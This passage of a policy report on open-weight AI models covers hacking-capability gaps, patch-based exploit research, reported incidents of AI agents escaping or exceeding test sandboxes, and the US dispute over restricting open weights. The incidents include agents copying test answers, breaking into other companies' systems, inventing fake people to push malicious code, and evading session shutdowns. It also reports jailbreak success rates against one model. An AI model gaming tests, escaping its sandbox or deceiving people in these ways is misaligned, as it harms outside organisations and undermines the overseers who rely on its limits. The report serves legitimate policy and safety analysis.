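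Estimates of the gap depend just as much on which open model has come out most recently. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4-Pro in April and reported that the gap was widening. Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and the gap in hacking narrowed again. Epoch's October figure predates the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, while Raschka's estimate of three months takes that model into account. Estimates for a single model also vary by test. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculated that V4-Pro was 2.2 months behind on the widely used Artificial Analysis index, while AISI put it five months behind on its separate tasks and more than seven on its simulated network.

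Estimating how much time defenders have to prepare requires measuring specific skills, not general ability. A hospital's IT department needs to know when a freely downloadable model will have a particular skill, such as breaking into a network unaided. AISI's network tests come closest to measuring this, although they are few and artificial. Raschka's figure is a fair guide to how soon a business can replace a closed model with an open one, but it is of little use to the hospital.

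Lyptus also offers a way of translating months into ability. It measures the length of hacking task a model can complete, in terms of how long a human expert would take, and finds that since 2024 this length has doubled about every 5.7 months. If that pace continues,

$$\frac{\text{open model's task length}}{\text{closed model's task length}} = 2^{-\text{gap}/5.7}$$

If the best open model is 5.7 months behind the best closed one, it can handle tasks half as long. If it is three months behind, it can handle tasks about 70% as long, and if it is ten months behind, about 30%. Open models are far from harmless under any of these estimates.

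Chinese companies made all the leading open models in these tests, so a rule that delayed only American open-weight releases would have given defenders no extra time in 2026. Restrictions on closed American models did give them extra time, because those models were ahead of the open ones.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Two Axios articles link open-source AI to hacking, but neither is strong evidence about open weights. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported interest in GLM-5.2 on criminal forums within days of its release, which doesn't show that anyone used the model in an attack. In August, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentioned an attack on Taiwan's government that used "open-source AI agents", but an agent is a program that directs a model, and that model may be closed.

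The NCSC provided better evidence on 24 November, when it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

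It is uncertain how much open weights contributed to this. The timing fits, because Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, just before the rise that the NCSC saw. But the best closed models had also improved over the summer, and people reselling access to them could have produced the same pattern. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic says Chinese companies used for distillation suggest that large-scale illicit access is possible. Kimi K3.1 Pro can explain little of the rise, since nobody could download it before November.

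A rule can require a developer to find and close resold accounts, but the developer can't cut off access to a model that someone has already downloaded. If most of the attacks used resold access, stricter duties for developers of closed models would help a good deal, and limits on open release would help much less.

The NCSC also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This weakens the preparation-time argument somewhat. Open models already have the cheap and fairly ordinary ability that such attacks require, so keeping the newest closed model from the public delays only the harder attacks that come next.

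### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was the main deliberate attempt to use preparation time. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI runs a comparable programme, Daybreak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in the programme's reputation.

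Firefox is the best-documented example. Its developer, Mozilla, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months together, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The model explains only part of the increase. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that its engineers had also become much better at steering such models and at separating real bugs from false alarms.

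The restriction gave these organisations a lead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale that spring, but it had safeguards and, in CAISI's tests, scored 41% on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview.

Restricting Mythos could not work for long, but it was still giving defenders time in June. That month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for attackers with powerful AI. Soon afterwards, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had come close enough to make the restriction pointless. But GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, scored well under half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.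 Anthropic considers GLM-5.3, which arrived less than five months after Mythos Preview, the first open model of a similar kind. Judged by AISI's network tests, defenders had about seven months before an open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a Mythos model.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, a much shorter version of the same idea, but few organisations can fix their software and install the fixes in that time.

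### Fixes that help attackers

Once 10,000 flaws are found, they still have to be fixed, and a fix can help attackers. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read a security fix once Mozilla adds it to the public code, days or weeks before users receive it. The fix shows an attacker where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use these fixes to build attacks. They gave it only what was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours per attack.

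It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. The attacker could have read files on the computer of anyone who visited a prepared web page. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole project, so a beginner could not simply have repeated it for $1,000. Similar attempts on Chrome, for about the same total, failed.

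So a defender who finds a flaw with a restricted model but repairs it slowly may leave users worse off once attackers can use an open model to identify the flaw from the repair. Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates. Ament and colleagues think this may still be too slow, and advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. Hospitals, factories and small firms often take far longer than browsers to install updates, and for them, faster installation may matter more than delaying the release of an open model by another month.

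### Open models in defence

Defenders can download the same models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the intrusion by OpenAI's models in July, The Decoder reports. eWeek writes that Z.ai had logged 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects by the time it announced GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues criticise the model's release but accept that its abilities can help people secure their systems.

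Users of open models can keep their code private and don't need the US government's permission. They also avoid closed models' filters, which block some legitimate security work because a request to test a flaw looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. A successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro costs about $42, so a business can afford to use the model to test its own network before a criminal attacks it.

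Even so, an attacker needs only one serious flaw that the defender hasn't repaired. Large companies have staff who can run such a model and act on what it finds. A small clinic probably has nobody to do this, and its attackers can now get for a few dollars what used to take an expert's time. In tests using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never got past those of the guarded Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals when they presented their attack as a security exercise.

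Nobody has yet measured whether attackers or defenders gain more, and Ament and colleagues expressly make no claim about it. The answer may change over time. In the first months after a model with a new ability can be downloaded, attackers have years of unrepaired flaws to choose from. Later, they should find fewer if software developers check new code with the same models before releasing it. That favours delaying the most capable open releases by months rather than banning them, provided that defenders get access during the delay and all the leading AI developers observe it.

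## Kimi K3 and loss-of-control risk after open release

In a loss of control, a model pursues an ordinary task by means its operators did not intend, and they cannot correct or stop it. Nobody chooses the harm, whereas a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital has chosen the target, and the model does what its operator wants. Checking customers' identities and refusing malicious requests are little help against loss of control, because the customer may be honest and the request harmless.

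Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. On 6 August an American start-up, Frontier Security, reported that the model had got out of a test environment.

### What Kimi K3 did

Frontier tested Kimi K3 on defensive security tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model off the internet. It had built the sandbox with Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Paganini (2026) quotes the firm's account in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*. The sandbox blocked most sites but allowed a few for installing software, including GitHub. Kimi K3 examined its network connection and found that it could reach GitHub. It then downloaded the test's public files from there and read the answer instead of solving the task.

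The only known damage was a worthless test score. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the model did not try to break into other companies' websites. Frontier called the behaviour specification gaming, which means reaching a measured goal in a way that the people who set it did not want. Kimi K3 acted against its operators' intentions, but nothing suggests they could not have stopped it, so this was at most a mild warning of a loss of control.

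Frontier and AISI disagreed about who was at fault. Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, reports that AISI said users of Inspect are responsible for configuring it, while Frontier said it had not meant to allow internet access. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, also took the incident as a sign that Kimi K3 lacks the internal guardrails of other models. Establishing that would require a comparison with American models in the same sandbox. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* reports that Frontier itself warned that other models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut. The lack of damage doesn't prove that Kimi K3 is safer, either. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) points out that the answers were freely available online, so the model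 had no need to break into anything.

### Closed models have done more damage

In July, OpenAI's models broke through the security of another company, Hugging Face, also to get test answers, according to Willison's *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) explains that OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters and put them in a sandbox without internet access.

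Meta had a similar incident with Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that an outside testing firm's configuration error let the model reach the internet, and that the model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, nearly four weeks after releasing the model publicly.

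AISI's *Incident Report* gives the most detailed account, covering 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so no model escaped from its sandbox. But in ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

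The rate of nine runs in 43, about one in five, is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do such things elsewhere, because errors in the instructions made some of the tasks look impossible and some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left for them.

| Model | Weights | Conduct during testing | Known effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | Reached GitHub and copied the answer | None |
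| GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model | Closed | Left the sandbox to steal answers | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Reached the internet through a configuration error | Changes to a company's internal systems |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | Tried to plant malicious code using fake identities | Attempted deception of real people, but no resulting harm found |

OpenAI has had many other cases and had published 19 by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the latest four as critical.

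Openness is therefore not the cause of this behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says that both companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that left internet access open, and on tasks so difficult that agents cheated. A configuration error had the same effect in Frontier's test.

The published cases don't show that open models behave better, either. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own records and disclosed what they found. A business that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines may never search its records, and Moonshot can't do it for them.

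### Correcting a fault after release

If researchers discover that a closed model tends to break into outside systems whenever it judges a task impossible, its developer can correct the model for every customer at once, search its records for earlier cases and warn the victims. OpenAI was still doing this when it answered questions about a separate incident, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

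The developer of an open-weight model cannot watch how agents built on it behave, so it may never hear of a fault. If it does, it can publish a better version, but each operator decides whether to install it, and a company that has fine-tuned the old version may have to repeat that work. The developer cannot recall the old version, and it cannot warn every operator because it has no full list of who runs the model.

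A closed developer's powers only help if it notices the problem. OpenAI's agents began writing to an outside wiki on 24 May, and some of the pages helped them work out when their sessions were about to end. A moderator started deleting the pages in June, and backup pages appeared. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June and the editing stopped the next day. If OpenAI stepped in after those visits, it took four weeks to notice the agents but only a day to stop them. If the agents had been running on an open-weight model, the moderator would have had to find out who was operating them.

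An operator can often stop an agent without the developer's help. AISI, not Anthropic, shut down the Mythos 5 runs, within an hour of the first alert, and it could have done the same with an open-weight model on its own machines. So open release makes little difference when a competent operator is watching, but a great deal when the operator is careless or wants the agent to continue. To use invented numbers, if 10,000 organisations ran a faulty model and 95% replaced it promptly, 500 would still be running it.

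The most serious possibility is an agent that keeps itself running after its operator tries to stop it. An open-weight model could download its weights from a public site to run somewhere else, while a closed model would first have to steal its own from a guarded server. The open-weight model would still need to pay for computers or break into them. Frontier reported no such behavior from Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3 is much weaker at hacking than the best closed models.

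Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, has since matched Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests. Those tests do not measure whether K3.1 Pro is as likely as Mythos 5 to exceed its instructions, which a developer needs to know before publishing the weights. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because internal tests had found "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). An open-weight developer can also delay a release, but it can't withdraw the weights after publishing them.

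### Who can run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model?

Kimi K3 is too large for most people to run themselves. NVIDIA (2026) lists it at 2.8 trillion parameters, with weights in a four-bit format. There are eight bits in a byte, so the weights alone need

$$\frac{2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 4}{8} = 1.4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}$$

or 1.4 terabytes of memory. The model needs more for the text it is working on. It uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, but this reduces the arithmetic and not the storage, since the next token may require different parameters.

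Kimi K3's weights would fill 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while gpt-oss-120b can run on one. An operator would probably rent three standard servers of eight processors each, 24 in total, to leave some working memory. At $2 per processor-hour, that would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month.

Most organisations that want to run Kimi K3 at a useful speed will therefore need a data centre, often one owned by someone else. This gives governments a possible point of oversight. MacCarthy argues that a US ban on a dangerous open model could be enforced through download sites and American cloud companies. A cloud company knows who is paying and can switch off a machine. If it also runs the model for its customers, it can filter requests and watch for agents that misbehave, which restores much of the control that the developer of a closed model has.

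This kind of oversight has large gaps. A company that only rents out machines may not know which model a customer is running, and finding out could mean inspecting private data. American authorities have little power over data centres abroad, as MacCarthy accepts. A well-funded criminal group can also afford $35,000 a month.

A data centre is not strictly necessary either. A single large server can hold the weights in ordinary memory, which is cheaper and slower than the memory on AI processors. At four bits each, 104 billion parameters take up 52 gigabytes, and the server must read about that much for each token. If it reads 500 gigabytes a second, it can produce at most about ten tokens a second. That is slow for a person waiting for an answer, but an agent running overnight could still write more than 250,000 tokens in eight hours.

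Smaller models derived from large ones weaken data-centre oversight further. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers came within eight points of R1 in competition mathematics. At four bits per parameter, it needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which a powerful home computer can provide. A model distilled from Kimi K3 might be equally easy to hide. Distillation may not pass on the ability to work unaided for hours and recover from mistakes, which matters more for loss of control than skill at mathematics. For now, data-centre oversight can cover many users of the largest open models, but it will cover fewer as smaller models improve.

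### Do open weights also make models easier to control?

Defenders of openness reply that outsiders can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission, as in Frontier's test. AISI, by contrast, could switch off the filters on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only because their developers had given it special access. Researchers with the weights can also examine a model's internal calculations and test corrections, which they can't do through an ordinary online service.

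Open weights make faults easier to find, but they don't get corrections into copies people already use. Frontier published its findings after Kimi K3's weights were out, too late for the early outside review that Z.ai arranged for GLM-5.3. Researchers can also learn less from weights about a fault's origin than about its effects. NVIDIA lists Kimi K3's training data as undisclosed, so researchers may be able to reproduce a fault without learning which training examples caused it.

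A second reply is that having many models available avoids a single point of failure. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off OpenAI's agents, and Willison thinks the incident is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Having several models to choose from also protects customers when one is withdrawn, as Fable was in June.

However, thousands of copies of Kimi K3 all have the same faults. Even models from different companies may fail in similar ways, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot all took forbidden shortcuts or exceeded their instructions within a few months. Using several suppliers protects well against an outage, but much less against a fault that common training methods produce.

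Defenders can also say that nobody has traced a catastrophe to an open release. That is reassuring about the smaller open models that people have been running since 2023, and a good reason not to burden their developers with rules meant for the frontier. It says little about Kimi K3 and its successors, which have been available for less than five months. Even if such models had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, the chance of five months without one would be

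$$(1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 0.59$$

or 59%. Smaller incidents may also go unnoticed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a non-profit that evaluates models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. With an open-weight model on private machines, that user may be the only person in a position to notice.

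## The American dispute over restricting open-weight models

Kimi K3 had alarmed officials in Washington before anyone reported its sandbox incident. Moonshot released the model as an online service on 16 July 2026 and, as Lawfare noted, planned to publish the weights on 27 July. On general tests it came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Within a week, senior officials were publicly discussing sanctions, and some were reviving plans for what amounted to a ban on Chinese open-weight models. More than 200 companies signed a letter defending open weights, and the administration backed off. In August it left open-weight models out of its new safety review.

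### What officials objected to

The idea of a ban predates Kimi K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes another 2025 plan, which would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

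In July 2026 US officials spoke mostly about theft. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said his office viewed Chinese distillation as theft of intellectual property. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models but could sanction foreign companies that stole from American ones, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and said that companies in both countries distil models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

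Sanctions for theft might deter distillation, but they are a poor safety measure because a model trained on stolen answers is no more dangerous than an identical model trained honestly. Bessent also wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models at the time.

Officials disagreed. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, warned that strict scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, benefiting the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release anything. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by the *New York Times*, says that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, debated sanctions and trade bans for weeks. They dropped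 the idea for the time being after Silicon Valley objected.

### The letter of 24 July

Microsoft organised the companies' letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. About two dozen companies, including Nvidia and Meta, signed at first. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft later reported more than 270. The letter does not mention China or Moonshot.

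Its economic argument is that few tasks need the most capable model. With open weights, a business can run a small, specialised model for routine work, keep its data in-house and avoid depending on one supplier. Cloud companies, chipmakers and software firms can compete to serve the same model, which lowers prices.

The signatories also argue that openness can make AI safer. Defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Many outside researchers can look for flaws in an open model, whereas a closed model may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If most of the economy relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure. The letter, published by Microsoft, concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it rejects prohibition. It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing,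 to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

That last phrase is ambiguous, which matters more for open weights than for most products. If a dangerous result in a pre-release test counts as a demonstrated harm, the signatories could accept compulsory testing. But if someone must be harmed first, any protection will come after the weights are in circulation.

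### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had not signed. On 27 July he published a reply for the company, partly to deny that Anthropic wanted a ban.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that whether a developer publishes its weights does not affect this risk, since the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He also fears cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that act against their operators' intentions. He thinks open weights may increase these dangers, but that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

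Anthropic therefore proposes other measures. It wants the government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, to act against industrial-scale distillation, and to require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, because that would be in its own interest.

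| Question | The letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government ban open-weight models? | No | No |
| Who gains more from open access to powerful models? | Defenders | Unclear, and perhaps attackers |
| What should it do about distillation? | Pursue unlawful extraction and leave the technique alone | Crack down on industrial-scale operations |
| Should developers have to test before release? | Testing is useful, with no call to make it compulsory | Yes, for all sufficiently capable models |

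The two sides disagree about defenders partly because they have different attacks in mind. The letter's example is cybersecurity, where a defender with a good model can find a flaw and write a fix within days. Amodei's example is biology, where he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Both could be right about their own field. Even in cybersecurity, the letter's argument is weaker for organisations that install fixes slowly.

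One incident from that July supports the letter. When Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models, safeguards in several leading closed models blocked the forensic work, and researchers finished it with GLM-5.2. China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, uses the case to argue that openness can strengthen security. The case shows that defenders benefit from having an open model at hand, but not that they benefit more than attackers do. A closed developer could also fix the problem by giving verified investigators a less restricted version.

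The two sides disagree less about distillation than their tone suggests. Amodei writes that he agrees with the letter about using targeted legal and commercial measures. The letter warns against sweeping restrictions on a common technique, while he stresses that distillation lets Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. Legitimate and illegitimate uses are hard to tell apart because both consist of asking a model questions and keeping the answers. A rule against fraudulent accounts would avoid that difficulty. It would cover the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic alleged in February, but not a business that openly paid for answers to test its own product.

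The next day, Amodei and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. This letter concerned the speed of progress rather than the release of weights.

### What each side stood to gain

Nearly everyone in this dispute argued for a policy that would help their business. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so wider use of these models means more sales. Nvidia also publishes its own open models. Microsoft and Amazon, which also signed the call for open-weight models, rent out the computers on which customers run them. DoorDash and Coinbase signed too, and both were saving money with Chinese models.

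Amodei acknowledges that a ban on cheap Chinese rivals would have protected Anthropic and says that was never his goal. But chip controls and action against distillation would slow the same rivals, so his rejection of a ban doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Compulsory testing would also cost Anthropic little extra, since it already tests its models extensively. Sacks accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

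OpenAI's position is the hardest to classify. It earns its money from closed models but also publishes gpt-oss. Shortly before the letter appeared, it had joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models and distillation, although a spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". OpenAI and Google did not initially sign the letter but did so over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not signed.

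These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't show which are true. Amodei's argument that a ban on business use would not stop criminals deserves some extra weight because it goes against his company's commercial interest.

### A federal review for closed models only

During this dispute, officials were finishing a procedure for reviewing new models before release. Trump had directed them to create it in a June executive order. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer may legally refuse to take part.

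In practice, refusal would be risky. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to force Fable off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model more widely only after officials agreed in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law from Congress.

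Officials presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose risks to national security, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risks. The government can examine such a model for 30 days before release. During that time, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release.

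The exclusion may be temporary. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick the week before. Some companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

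Outsiders know all this only from people who attended briefings or spoke to those who did. The administration had still not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers. Without the text, developers can't plan for the rules, and nobody outside government can check whether officials apply them evenly.

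### Is the exclusion proportionate?

The best argument for leaving open models out of a voluntary American review is that it would not cover the ones that worry Washington most. Joseph Hoefer, an AI policy lobbyist, told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. If the United States delayed only its own open models, customers could download Chinese ones in the meantime. The review's terms are also a better fit for a company that guards its models closely than for one that develops them with outside contributors.

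The effect of including them can be estimated roughly. Raschka calculated that the best American open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by about six months in December. A 30-day review that delayed its release by the full period would widen the gap to about seven months. That is a real but modest disadvantage against Chinese rivals only three months behind, and a developer could use some of the time to prepare the launch.

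MacCarthy argues that open models should be included because the reasons for reviewing closed models apply equally to them. His best example is Meta, which still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after the incident with its closed predecessor, Muse Spark 1.1. The exclusion would exempt the new model from review because Meta is publishing its weights, even though publication makes any missed fault impossible to correct.

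The exclusion also fails the necessity test if its aim is to protect start-ups and researchers. The framework already leaves out models below the state of the art, so small developers would usually avoid the review whether their models were open or closed. The exclusion matters only for open-weight models at the frontier, whose developers are likely to be large. Excluding models by capability alone would protect small developers just as well.

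So far the exclusion may have had little effect, since an American open model six months behind the frontier might not count as state-of-the-art. It could matter more in future. Axios quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House AI adviser, who thinks the arrangement could help Chinese open-source companies. The review delays American closed models but not Chinese open ones. If the best closed models are three months ahead and the review delays each by 30 days, they lose a third of their lead. Adding American open models to the review would not change this. The remedy would be a shorter review or one that Chinese developers also had to pass.

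#### Can anyone enforce safeguards on an open model?

A common objection to reviewing open models is that users can remove any safeguards the review requires. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to omit them.

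That reply understates the difference, since only a closed developer can refuse suspicious fine-tuning requests and close accounts. A better answer is that a reviewer can remove the refusals before testing the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Yoon's example would then be a reason for the review. (By itself, it says little about marginal risk.)

A government can also examine an open model without the developer joining an American scheme, as the assessment of Kimi K3 showed. AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before the planned release of its weights. They could test the model that early because Moonshot had offered it online first. The assessment covered only hacking, and Kimi K3 was far enough behind the leading American models that nobody had to decide what to do about a model that failed.

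MacCarthy wants to ban any failing model, but critics say this is unenforceable. The AI reporter Tony Peng points out that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and notes that governments still ban guns, child pornography and copyright infringement. The gun comparison is weak, because a gun costs money to make and police can confiscate it, while a file can be copied without limit. Copyright is a closer comparison. Laws against piracy never eliminated illegal copies, but they kept most businesses from using them openly.

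### What a ban could reach

The Entity List is poorly suited to stopping Americans from using published weights. It restricts exports to a listed company, and downloading a file from that company is not an export to it. Z.ai is already on the list, yet Coinbase moved some of its work to Z.ai's GLM models this year. A ban would need other legal tools and would have to target the places where people obtain or run a model.

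| Where a ban could apply | What it could achieve | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites such as Hugging Face | Remove the easiest source of the weights | Existing copies and foreign sites |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services | End the model's sale as a ready-made service | Private machines, foreign data centres and unidentified models on rented ones |
| Federal agencies and their contractors | End known use through purchasing rules | Products built on a Chinese model without saying so |
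| Other American businesses | Deter open use | Secret use and renamed derivatives |
| Foreign criminals and governments | Almost nothing | Copies abroad |

How well a ban would work depends on its purpose. It looks unsuitable as protection against skilled attackers, since they are mostly outside the law's reach or willing to break it, but it could deter amateurs who would give up if the download were hard to find. It would also hamper anyone who needs an American data centre to run a model as large as Kimi K3.

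Protecting government systems from hidden flaws is a different aim, and a purchasing rule suits it much better. The government knows who its contractors are and can require them to disclose their software. Such a rule also doesn't restrict other users.

A general ban would do far more damage. According to the China Daily commentary, nearly 200 start-ups told the White House that losing Chinese open models would cripple hundreds of American AI businesses. They had a reason to exaggerate, but the price differences in June were large enough to make some of the harm credible. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares them to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised domestic prices. A ban limited to models that had failed a published test would be easier to defend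 as necessary, and it would also apply to dangerous American models.

### Does restriction move use out of sight?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative moves people into channels that nobody can inspect. He expects more of the activity to remain auditable if a government also subsidises access to monitored cloud services, though people determined to avoid oversight will still leave.

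Gomes's argument that restricting open models leads people to hide their use is plausible, but his evidence is indirect. The smuggling case concerns chips, and the survey of prohibited AI tools concerns employers' rules, which a worker can break with a phone. Gomes also cites the growth of open models. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million, and free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers. This makes hidden use easy, but it doesn't show that restriction causes it, because most of the growth took place while people were free to download the models.

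A better test would follow the same users before and after a government restricted a model. The closest example is the withdrawal of Fable, a closed model, in June. Most of the work that Hua could trace moved to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic also monitors. This fits Gomes's view that a good supervised alternative keeps users where they can be monitored, but it counts against any broader claim that restriction usually drives them into unmonitored use.

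Banning Chinese open models would also sacrifice less visibility, because a company that runs Qwen on its own machines is already hidden. A ban would mainly affect companies that use such models openly through American cloud providers. Law-abiding companies would probably switch to another model, and the remaining users would be harder to find. Total hidden use might rise or fall, and nobody has measured either effect.

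Gomes has stronger evidence about who restrictions would harm abroad. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. Elsewhere, an open model small enough for ordinary servers may be the only way to use advanced AI without sending data to a foreign company. An order to remove models from Hugging Face would affect those users, unlike a rule on American federal contractors, so a fair assessment of the order's burden has to include them.

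### The House chairmen's report

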